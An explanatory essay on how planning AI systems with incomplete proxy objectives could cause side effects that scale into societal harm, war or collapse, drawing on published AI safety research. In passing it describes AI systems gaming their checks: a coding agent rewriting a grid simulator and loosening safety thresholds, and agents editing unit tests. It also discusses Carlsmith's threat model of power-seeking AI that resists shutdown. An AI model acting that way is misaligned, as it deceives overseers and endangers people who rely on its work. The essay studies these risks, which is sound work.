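# How the side effects of planning AI systems could threaten humanity's survival, and when they could lead to war

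## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers argue that systems that plan towards a goal could endanger humanity's survival even if no person or machine intends it. They argue that these systems could do damage as a side effect of pursuing their goals, and that enough damage could destabilise whole societies and lead to war or collapse, from which humanity might not recover.

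An invented case shows how it could start. A power company runs a grid that relies heavily on one large dam. It hands the daily running of the grid to an AI system and tells it to keep electricity cheap and the lights on. Hydropower is the cheapest source available, so the system runs the turbines hard through a dry summer and lets the reservoir fall. Bills go down and there are no blackouts. But a town gets its drinking water from the reservoir, and farmers across the border irrigate from the river below it, which is nearly dry by August. The system has followed its instruction, which didn't mention the town or the farmers.

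### Planning, objectives and side effects

A planning AI chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes by some measure, called its objective. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a similar notion, "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to pick its moves, plans in this sense. A thermostat does not, because it never compares possible futures. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to bring about some result. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system counts as planning if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, whatever happens inside it.

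Engineers can make a language model part of a planning system by putting it in a loop. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a loop in which the model picks a step, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and picks the next step. The permissions people give the system determine how much it can affect, but they don't guarantee that it will act well.

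The power company's instruction might become a score like this one:

score = −(cost in dollars) − 1,000,000 × (hours of blackout)

The score does not include the reservoir's level. Two plans with the same cost and blackouts get the same score even if one leaves the reservoir full and the other leaves it empty, and a plan that saves one more dollar by emptying it scores higher than both. The system will hold water back if it predicts a power shortage in October, but nothing in the score makes it save any for drinking.

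This score is a proxy objective, meaning that it stands in for what people want but captures only part of it. Most objectives that anyone can write down are proxies, and a proxy isn't necessarily defective. Sienicki and Sienicki show algebraically that if the written score is just a rescaled version of what people want (multiplied by a positive constant, with another constant added), every plan keeps its rank. For example, counting the grid's costs in euros would change the numbers without changing any decision. A proxy is defective when people would refuse at least one of the plans with the highest score. Even then, the system may not carry out that plan, because it may have learned its task imperfectly or a safeguard may block the action.

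A side effect is a change to the world that a plan causes but its objective does not count. The term took hold in AI safety after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot earns reward only for moving the box, so it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task.

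Side effects that everyone likes don't need to be prevented, but Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects tend to be harmful because the world already reflects much of what people prefer. Someone put the vase where it is, for example, and disturbing such an arrangement without regard to its purpose will more often make things worse than better. The paper also compares harmful side effects to negative externalities, the economists' term for harm that a transaction does to people outside it.

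"Change" has to be measured against a baseline. If engineers penalised the grid system for every departure from the reservoir's level on the first of May, they would also penalise it for the drought, and give it a reason to resist rain, evaporation and other people's use of the water. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the system done nothing. That is better, but doing nothing can also be drastic, as when a robot stops while carrying something heavy or a grid controller stops sending commands. The researchers also suggest using a known safe way of doing the job as the baseline. For the dam, that means comparing the August reservoir with the one a careful human operator would have left.

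Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well without doing its job. A cleaning robot that switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess is hacking its reward, and so is a grid controller that tampers with the blackout meter. Draining the reservoir is a side effect, because the controller that does it still delivers cheap and steady power, and its owners may be delighted with it for months.

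### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three sources of harm, largely by who or what is at fault. Misuse is a person's unethical use of AI, most clearly when the person means harm. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction of many actors and systems, with no single misuse or malfunction to blame.

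Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring the war about, though the trains ran as designed. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a case that looks like a plain accident, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A more careful engineer might have helped, but the next one would have faced the same pressure. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test,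 a cause is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same.

Under this scheme, side effects begin as accidents. Amodei and colleagues class them that way because they result from a designer writing down the wrong objective. In the case of the dam, one engineer could have added a line about drinking water. But suppose twenty companies compete on price along the same river, each with a planner like this. A company that tells its planner to spare the river has to charge more and loses customers to the rest, and the river runs dry anyway. Fixing the problem now takes a rule that binds all twenty companies, because better engineering at any one of them is not enough. Where the river crosses a border, there may be no authority that can impose such a rule.

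The line between the categories is blurry. Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The dam example fits there if the company carries on after the town has complained. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead divides the risks into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and "rogue" AIs, and puts the optimisation of flawed objectives in the last category. These labels are mostly useful for finding a remedy, and none of them determines how dangerous side effects are.

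### How this differs from an AI that seeks power

Carlsmith examines a different route to disaster, in which AI systems work to gain and keep power over people. This route requires more sophisticated AI, and he writes about "APS" systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans. They also have strategic awareness, with models of the world good enough for them to work out what would follow from getting more computing power, or from stopping humans who tried to switch them off. Such a system could find power useful for almost any objective, and would then have an incentive to resist correction.

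The grid controller needs only the ability to plan. It doesn't model its owners or plan to keep them away from the off switch. Carlsmith compares this passive kind of harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but has no goal of spreading. An APS system with a bad objective would try to spread, and it might be more intelligent than the people containing it.

For this reason Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. His probability estimate (about 5 per cent by 2070, later revised to above 10 per cent) covers only that route. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. So it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time.

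This is a serious objection to the argument from side effects, and in principle there are two ways to answer it. First, correction may fail because the harm has no single off switch, as with the twenty companies on the river. Second, the harm may set off something that does resist correction. If a war over the river began in August, switching off the grid controller in September would not end it, because armies would already be in the field and governments would refuse to lose. The resistance would then come from people rather than from the machine, where Carlsmith looks for it.

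### Which disasters count as existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two outcomes that people could survive. One is an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The other is a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's direction, which could happen even if people live in material comfort. A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which recovery remains possible, so it could kill billions of people without being existential.

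The definition of existential catastrophe is imprecise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions and asks, among other things, whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice affects whether some wars count as existential catastrophes. If a war left humanity a one-in-a-thousand chance of full recovery, humanity would in some sense keep its potential but lose nearly all of the expected value of its future.

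However one draws the line, severe disruption is a much weaker claim than irreversible loss. Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation as a product:

P(existential outcome and catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all the permanent outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Evidence that AI could ruin economies or start a war bears on the first factor, but Q depends on other matters, such as whether the survivors keep enough knowledge and organisation to rebuild. Human populations are also widely dispersed and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Even a very long collapse need not be permanent, since people might still recover after centuries.

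A risk factor is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which are states able to fight a major war against any other (today chiefly the United States, China and Russia). Humanity could well survive such a war, but the war might lead the countries fighting it to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to spend heavily on inventing worse ones.

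In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply this idea to AI. They hypothesise that some documented effects of AI can act as risk factors, making already known dangers more likely. This does not require human-level AI. Their diagram traces causal paths from AI to dangers such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The paths run through social media, cybersecurity, and relations between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens. Paths through relations between states lead to five of the six sources of risk that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify. Tension between states can lead to an AI arms race, which diverts money and attention from every other danger. Polarised politics also makes it harder for governments to respond to any of these dangers.

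They describe their work as a position paper. Their diagram includes no probabilities, they call the comparisons they draw from it highly uncertain, and they do not weigh the harm AI might do against the help it might give. Their hypothesis is also wider than the argument about planning, since it covers deliberate disinformation and surveillance as well as unintended effects. It adds a missing step to that argument by describing how AI could endanger humanity's future through the quarrels and failures of human institutions.

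### The argument in four links

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Side effects occur.** Planning AI systems in real use damage things that their objectives leave out, and people do not stop them in time.
2. **They reach the scale of a society.** The damage from many systems, or from a few very powerful ones, adds up to harm that a whole country feels, for instance in its jobs, its politics or its basic services.
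3. **They cause war or collapse.** The harm brings states into armed conflict, or breaks down the institutions that hold a society together.
4. **The result is irreversible.** The war or collapse ends in extinction or in a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Engineers may learn to write objectives that leave less out, or to catch the damage early. Harm may stay local, as most industrial harm does. Governments may absorb a great deal of harm and still settle their disputes without fighting. For example, two states that share a dry river can sign a water treaty. People may also rebuild after a terrible war. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link needs its own argument, so that even strong proof of the first is not evidence for the fourth.

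That does not make the links statistically independent. Rivalry between great powers could make several of them more likely at once, because states in a race have reason to cut corners on safety and are already closer to war. Nor would breaking one link remove all danger from side effects. People might hand over so many decisions to automated systems that they permanently lose the means of taking them back. Humanity would then have lost its future without a war or a collapse.

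## Why would a capable planner damage things its objective leaves out?

A scarce resource and an objective that ignored some of that resource's uses were enough for the grid controller to cause damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a mathematical model with these two conditions to work out when a planner leaves people worse off than before they switched it on.

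### A planner with a limited budget

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …), one for each attribute that people care about. Total value, U(s), rises with each attribute. Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a second function that also rises with each attribute. No attribute k can fall below its floor, bₖ.

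People can change this world only through the planner. They give it a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The planner then moves the world from one possible state to the next until the proxy score is as high as the resource limit allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

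Suppose that the proxy is the sum of those two, that all four floors are zero, and that the feed starts in plain chronological order, which is good for diversity and well-being. The planner could then take the feed through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
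| 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises with each row. Total value peaks at 20, the most the limit allows, then falls to 14.1, about a fifth below its starting value.

Value rises at first because the designers happened to name two attributes that started low. The limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so each added point uses up more of it when the attribute is already high. At the start, raising revenue by one point reduces diversity by about 0.3 points. By the third row, it reduces diversity by 3.4 points. Between the third row and the fourth, the planner gives up 4 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.6 points of revenue and engagement.

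Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the quantity behind this "sensitivity". It is the value that people get from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here that equals 1/(2sᵢ), which starts at 0.25 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity. In the second row it is 0.1 for all four attributes, so no further trade can help. After that, the planner takes from the attributes that people are now short of. A company that stopped a trial near the second row would see higher revenue and better-off users, and would have little reason to expect the decline.

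### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about proxies of this kind, provided that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it names. Theorem 1 concerns where the planner ends up. If the world settles at a state s*, then

sₖ* = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

Every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the feed had settled with diversity slightly above zero. The planner could still raise its score by cutting diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue, so the feed would not have settled.

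This need not be a disaster, because some floors are harmless. If the grid controller's objective had left out only the company's lawn, the worst result would be brown grass. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Choose any level of value u, however low. The planner will eventually push total value down to u or below if two conditions hold:

1. For every choice of u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, form a compact set.
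2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, bₖ < B, where the cut-off B depends on u and on the proxy.

Loosely, compactness means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns to every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee it. Given both conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the designers name and whatever algorithm the planner uses. Without compactness, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy, which the planner can maximise while total value keeps returning to some fixed level.

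The size of the loss depends heavily on how low the floor is. In the feed, floors of zero stopped the loss at a fifth of the starting value, but running out of drinking water would harm a town far more than losing variety would harm a feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the planner can eventually bring about whichever possible state scores highest, which gives it enormous reach. The theorem does not show that a controller with access to one dam could do more than empty one reservoir.

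### Naming everything, with small mistakes

Putting all four attributes into the objective may not be enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that omit something, when a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), studied one such case, where the objective covers everything but trades one attribute against another at the wrong rate.

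The feed example shows roughly how much the rate matters. If the designers name all four attributes but count revenue and engagement quality double, the planner ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), which is worth 19.0 and is better than the start. If they count those two ten times as much as the others, it ends at (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), which is worth 15.5 and is worse than the start. The break-even weight is about 3.4. So in this example, designers who name every attribute can get the weights quite wrong and still improve on the start.

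A state is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes can't grow without bound, some objective that names every attribute will push total value down to a given level exactly when a state on the frontier is worth that little. For the feed, the worst state on the frontier is all revenue and nothing else, worth 10. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it spends the whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

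They also ask whether testing could catch a bad objective before anyone deploys it. In their example, a controller sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The controller's objective has the same first three values but gives the collision a 1, so the controller chooses the crash even though its objective matches people's values on three of the four settings. Twenty switches would give more than a million settings, and an objective could match people's values on all but one of them and still rank the crash first.

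The main theorem extends this to a continuous world. Suppose engineers accept an objective only if it rarely differs from people's values by more than some small tolerance. At least one catastrophic objective will pass any such test that is less than perfect. The proof constructs an objective that matches people's values almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst possible state. A strong enough planner will eventually find the spike.

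Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one. That would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. They acknowledge that their spiked objective is "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorem is therefore of little use as a forecast. There is no obvious reason why training would produce a railway controller that is sensible about everything except one collision, which it ranks above all else.

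Some errors are more natural than a spike, however. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that reward the goal but also give a small reward for an intermediate step. In one example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system then spends a long time in an ordinary state that brings little. Its average reward is higher if it stays at the intermediate step forever, so the best plan is to stay there. A company could easily make this mistake by giving the grid controller a small reward for a full reservoir, because full reservoirs are useful later. The controller might then hoard water through a drought.

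### Why competence can be the problem

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim than Cross and colleagues. They argue that under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores methods leads to catastrophe if the planner is capable enough. Such an objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the planner may find methods that nobody thought to forbid.

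The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two systems that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about the world. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there. Such a system does no good and little harm, so its expected value, V₀, is roughly the value of the world before anyone deployed the AI. The second system understands the world extremely well but pursues an arbitrary objective unrelated to people's wishes. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people would probably find the results terrible. Its value has mean V̄ and standard deviation σ̄. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

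This definition is much looser than that of an existential catastrophe. If the threshold is close to V₀, an AI that leaves its owners slightly worse off than doing nothing would have has caused a "catastrophe". But the definition does explain why competence can be dangerous. Marklund and colleagues chose conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, because a system that understands nothing can't move the world far from where it was.

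Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. When the grid later needs a protective shutdown, none happens, and the result may be a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would struggle even to write a change that the engineers would accept. Rewriting the simulator is reward hacking, but the lost safety margin is a side effect, because the company did ask for fewer outages.

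The company can forbid this trick once somebody notices it but, as with the cleaning robot, nobody can list every possible failure in advance. Marklund and colleagues make that point precise with a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance a fully informed planner has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† to one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The bound is divided by p, which makes it larger, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to supply a long list of acceptable alternatives.

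Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. No designer could supply that much data. Milder assumptions give a much smaller bound. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would be a large but not impossible record of human preferences.

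The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the planner can't use how people feel about one flooded town to predict how they feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and the planner can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound stays very large if the outcomes within a group are about equally attainable. Ruling out generalisation between groups is still a severe restriction. People who object to a flooded town also object to a burnt one, and both objections appear many times in the human writing used to train language models.

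Their other main result is more encouraging. If the planner optimises only weakly, so that its behaviour stays close to a harmless baseline, then any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, is enough for some proxy and some degree of optimisation to do better than V₀, provided that some of the baseline behaviours really are better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It is the same rise and fall as in the feed, where a planner that stopped halfway did a lot of good. But the theorem doesn't specify where to stop, and the right place may change as systems improve. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the related argument that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, without any deliberate deception, so the quality of the proxy matters more as capability grows.

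### Do today's AI agents plan like this?

The theorems describe a system that optimizes one fixed objective as far as it can. Recommender systems fit this description reasonably well, because many rank posts by an explicit measure of engagement. Agents built on language models fit it less well. Developers first train the underlying model to predict human text, which is closer to imitation than to pursuing outcomes. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, but they often keep the model close to its original version and stop training early. After that, they freeze its parameters and deploy it.

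Marklund and colleagues describe their results as applying to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but they concede that a deployed system with frozen parameters is "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective". These statements are compatible because the training objective might be disastrous if something maximised it fully, while training shapes the deployed model towards that objective only for a limited time. Such a model could still behave as though it were maximising something, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe. They point to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. Those agents were pursuing a score on a task, but this doesn't show that they keep the same objective across tasks.

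It may not be possible to measure whether a system is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine the two usual methods, watching how a system behaves and looking for goals in the model's internal states. They find technical and conceptual problems with both and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, it is better to ask the narrower question of whether the things an agent's instructions omit get better or worse as the agent gains time, tools and skill at a task.

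Some side effects come from ignorance, and others from an objective that leaves something out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars had a sensible instruction not to hit obstacles, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would make the birds fly away. Engineers solved the problem by adding that knowledge. Greater competence should prevent mistakes like this, but it won't help with another of the paper's examples, a car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians because its objective counts only travel time. A better driver with that objective would have no reason to slow down.

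The theorems are best read as a warning about what happens as systems optimise harder and can affect more of the world, but they don't show that current language-model agents will reduce everything they ignore to its lowest possible value.

### Changing the objective in time

In the social-media example, the simplest remedy is to check the feed when it reaches the second row and stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this by letting people inspect the world at regular intervals and then stop the planner, leave its objective alone or replace it. If people always name the J attributes that are currently most sensitive, then by Theorem 3 there is a region around the current state where any gain in the proxy is also a gain in total value. If people keep repeating this, value rises until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

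The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The planner must not waste resources, because if it might wreck diversity for a vanishingly small gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly relative to how often people check on it, and must not interfere when they change its objective. People must be able to see every attribute, including the community well-being that the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

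Saisubramanian and colleagues list practical difficulties with using feedback to correct a system. People's feedback is expensive to collect and often biased or late. Rewriting the objective can make a system worse at its job or create new risks, so engineers have to test it again and may have to suspend the service while they do. For side effects that aren't critical to safety, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose letting the system give up a fixed amount of performance to reduce the damage. They don't recommend this for dangerous side effects, because the task still takes priority over avoiding them.

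### Penalising impact, and stopping short of the best plan

A second approach is to discourage the planner from changing things at all. In the strictest version, it must leave every omitted attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but a gain may not be possible. In the feed, holding diversity and well-being at 6.78 each leaves only 8 of the 100 units of budget for revenue and engagement quality, and their current levels of 2 each are already the best use of those 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two approaches would reach the best possible state. At each step, people name the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the planner trades between those two while leaving the rest alone. But this requires the conditions for both approaches to hold at once.

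Researchers have also built softer penalties, which Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, summarise. The designer subtracts a term from the reward:

new reward = task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The number β sets how much the deviation matters. Relative reachability measures deviation as the average loss in the system's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase scores badly because no later action can restore it. Attainable utility preservation instead penalises changes in the system's ability to pursue a set of other objectives. Even randomly chosen objectives prevented side effects in some simple problems, and a version with a single extra objective also worked in SafeLife, a more complex test environment.

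Both measures concern what the AI system itself could still do. A grid controller that can't farm may lose none of its abilities when the river that farmers rely on dries up.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of plans instead of always taking the best. In the railway example with twenty switches, a quantilizer using the top tenth of settings would pick the single disastrous one about once in 100,000 decisions. That is much better than picking it every time, but it may not be enough for a busy railway. A quantilizer also gives no protection if harmful plans fill most of the top tenth.

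*Alignment via Generalization* proposes training a system on some proxies for what people want and testing it on others it has never seen. For the feed, engineers might train on revenue and engagement, then check the results against surveys of well-being. That could expose a bad trade-off before the system reaches millions of users, if the surveys cover what the training left out.

### Planning with other people in mind

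Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take a more direct route and build the welfare of others into the planner's reward. In simplified form:

reward = α₁ × (the planner's own reward) + α₂ × (the expected reward of others)

The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The "others" may be people, other AI systems or natural processes such as waterways, so the idea applies well to the dam.

They tested it in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds laid out in squares. In one experiment, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, and then make a box. With α₁ fixed at 1 and α₂ below about 0.011, the first agent kept the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish its task and scored −123. With α₂ between 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and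 raised the second's by 90, so an α₂ of little more than one per cent of α₁ was enough to change the first agent's behaviour. With α₂ above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which reversed their positions without improving the total score.

Consideration for one party can hurt another. In another gridworld, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The first agent walks around the garden if it gives the second agent a small weight. If the weight is large, it builds a fence, though this considerably reduces its own reward, and the third agent has to take the long way too.

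The method depends on knowing what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues supplied that knowledge in their experiments and did not address how to get it in the real world. They also note that the weights are hard to choose because different parties may measure their gains on very different scales. At the dam, somebody would have to tell the controller how much the town's drinking water is worth compared with the crops across the border, and the two governments might well disagree.

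## How could the side effects of many systems add up to harm to a whole society?

A badly directed grid controller can empty a reservoir, but its owners can replace the controller the following week. To harm a whole country, side effects would have to come from a system with enormous reach or from many ordinary systems at once. Ordinary systems could cause that much harm without any breakthrough in AI, but only if their damage adds up faster than people repair it.

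In *TASRA* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable. When no single group, such as a company or an army, is mainly responsible for the technology, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. When one group is mainly responsible, its members may not have expected the technology to affect society much, or may have expected a large effect but not a harmful one. They may also have seen the harm coming and let it happen for profit or influence, which Critch and Russell call willful indifference. The remaining categories cover criminals and states that mean to do harm. In all the others, the harm can be a side effect.

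### The same objective, copied many times

Developers spend heavily to train a model and can then run millions of copies of it, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A choice that is harmless when one copy makes it may be harmful when a million copies do. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that suggests a lunch break in Central Park, which is pleasant for one person but terrible if a million people take the advice on the same day.

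Suppose a planner running one farm's irrigation pump lowers the district's water table by a tenth of a millimetre a year. No test on one farm would detect that. If 20,000 farms install the planner, the water table falls by two metres a year and wells start to run dry. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should usually behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running, so each copy needs at least a rough idea of how many others there are.

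This is probably the easiest of these problems to stop. One company makes all the pumps and can fix them with one update, so a government that wants the fix knows which company to contact. A charge for groundwater would also work, because each planner would then count the water as a cost. Suing is harder because no farmer can show which of 20,000 pumps dried up a particular well, though a court could hold the maker responsible for all of them together.

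The harm is harder to stop if the maker has given the software away. In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, more than half of people in their twenties come to rely on a free advice chatbot that runs without an internet connection. It often tells users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Whole groups of friends get the same advice, so many of them quit their jobs or studies together, and unemployment rises. The developers can't recall the program because it is already on millions of private computers.

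### Errors that arrive together

Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Hammond and colleagues list this among the risks of networks of AI agents, under homogeneity and correlated failures.

Suppose that a thousand towns each have a controller managing their water, and each controller has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a drought and letting its town run dry. If the errors are independent, about ten towns run dry in a typical drought, and the other towns can send them tankers. The chance that more than thirty run dry is less than one in ten million. If all the controllers share one model and make the same mistake at the same time, no town runs dry in 99 droughts out of 100, but in the other one all thousand do, and none has water to send to the rest.

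Both cases average ten dry towns per drought, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference. Real systems lie somewhere in between, because towns have different rivers and sensors even when they buy the same software. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers still test AI systems in isolation, which can't reveal how much their errors coincide.

An insurer covering all thousand towns could pay ten claims but perhaps not a thousand, so it would have good reason to charge less to towns that used different models or kept a manual backup. Liability deters less than it seems to, because a software company that owed damages to a thousand towns at once would go bankrupt long before it had paid them. A law could require some variety among suppliers of essential services. But if the towns all agree on which controller is best, variety means that some of them have to accept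 a worse one.

### When caution loses customers

The example of twenty power companies on one river showed how competition can defeat a careful engineer. Suppose that a company gains $3 million a year by running the river down and does $10 million of damage. Suppose also that the twenty companies share all the damage equally, which makes the problem as easy as possible to solve.

A company that damages the river gains $3 million and bears only $0.5 million of the damage it causes, so it comes out $2.5 million ahead whatever the others do. When all twenty companies do this, each gains $3 million but loses $10 million. Each would be $7 million better off if they all stopped, but a company that stopped alone would be $2.5 million worse off.

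None of this requires AI, and human managers have overfished and polluted for the same reason. AI could make it worse in two ways. First, it may be better than people at finding whatever the market rewards, including things that hurt people. Second, a company that waits for a person to approve each decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, so Hammond and colleagues expect systems that act without a human in the loop to have a competitive advantage. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the point to public institutions, which may come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

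A charge of more than $2.5 million on each company that runs the river down would solve the problem in the example, as would a law with a large enough fine. Critch and Russell point to food safety as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health although nobody can taste it. American regulators deal with this by testing food and requiring legible records from the businesses that sell it, even though food companies compete with each other. But the rule has to cover every competitor. Critch and Russell warn that rules in only a few places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere without stopping them.

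Public anger can push a government to impose the charge if people can tell what is hurting them. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a company's automated testing has learned to create problems for users that only the company's products solve. Worried employees get an outside auditor to examine the company, but the auditor can't make sense of the system and finds no fault, and the company carries on.

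### Systems that react faster than people

Planners also respond to each other. Two controllers on the same river might each draw extra water when the other does, in case the river runs short. Suppose each extra draw is 10 per cent larger than the one that prompted it. After fifty responses, the extra draw is 117 times its original size, if the river can supply that much. If each is 10 per cent smaller instead, the extra draw shrinks to almost nothing over the same number of responses.

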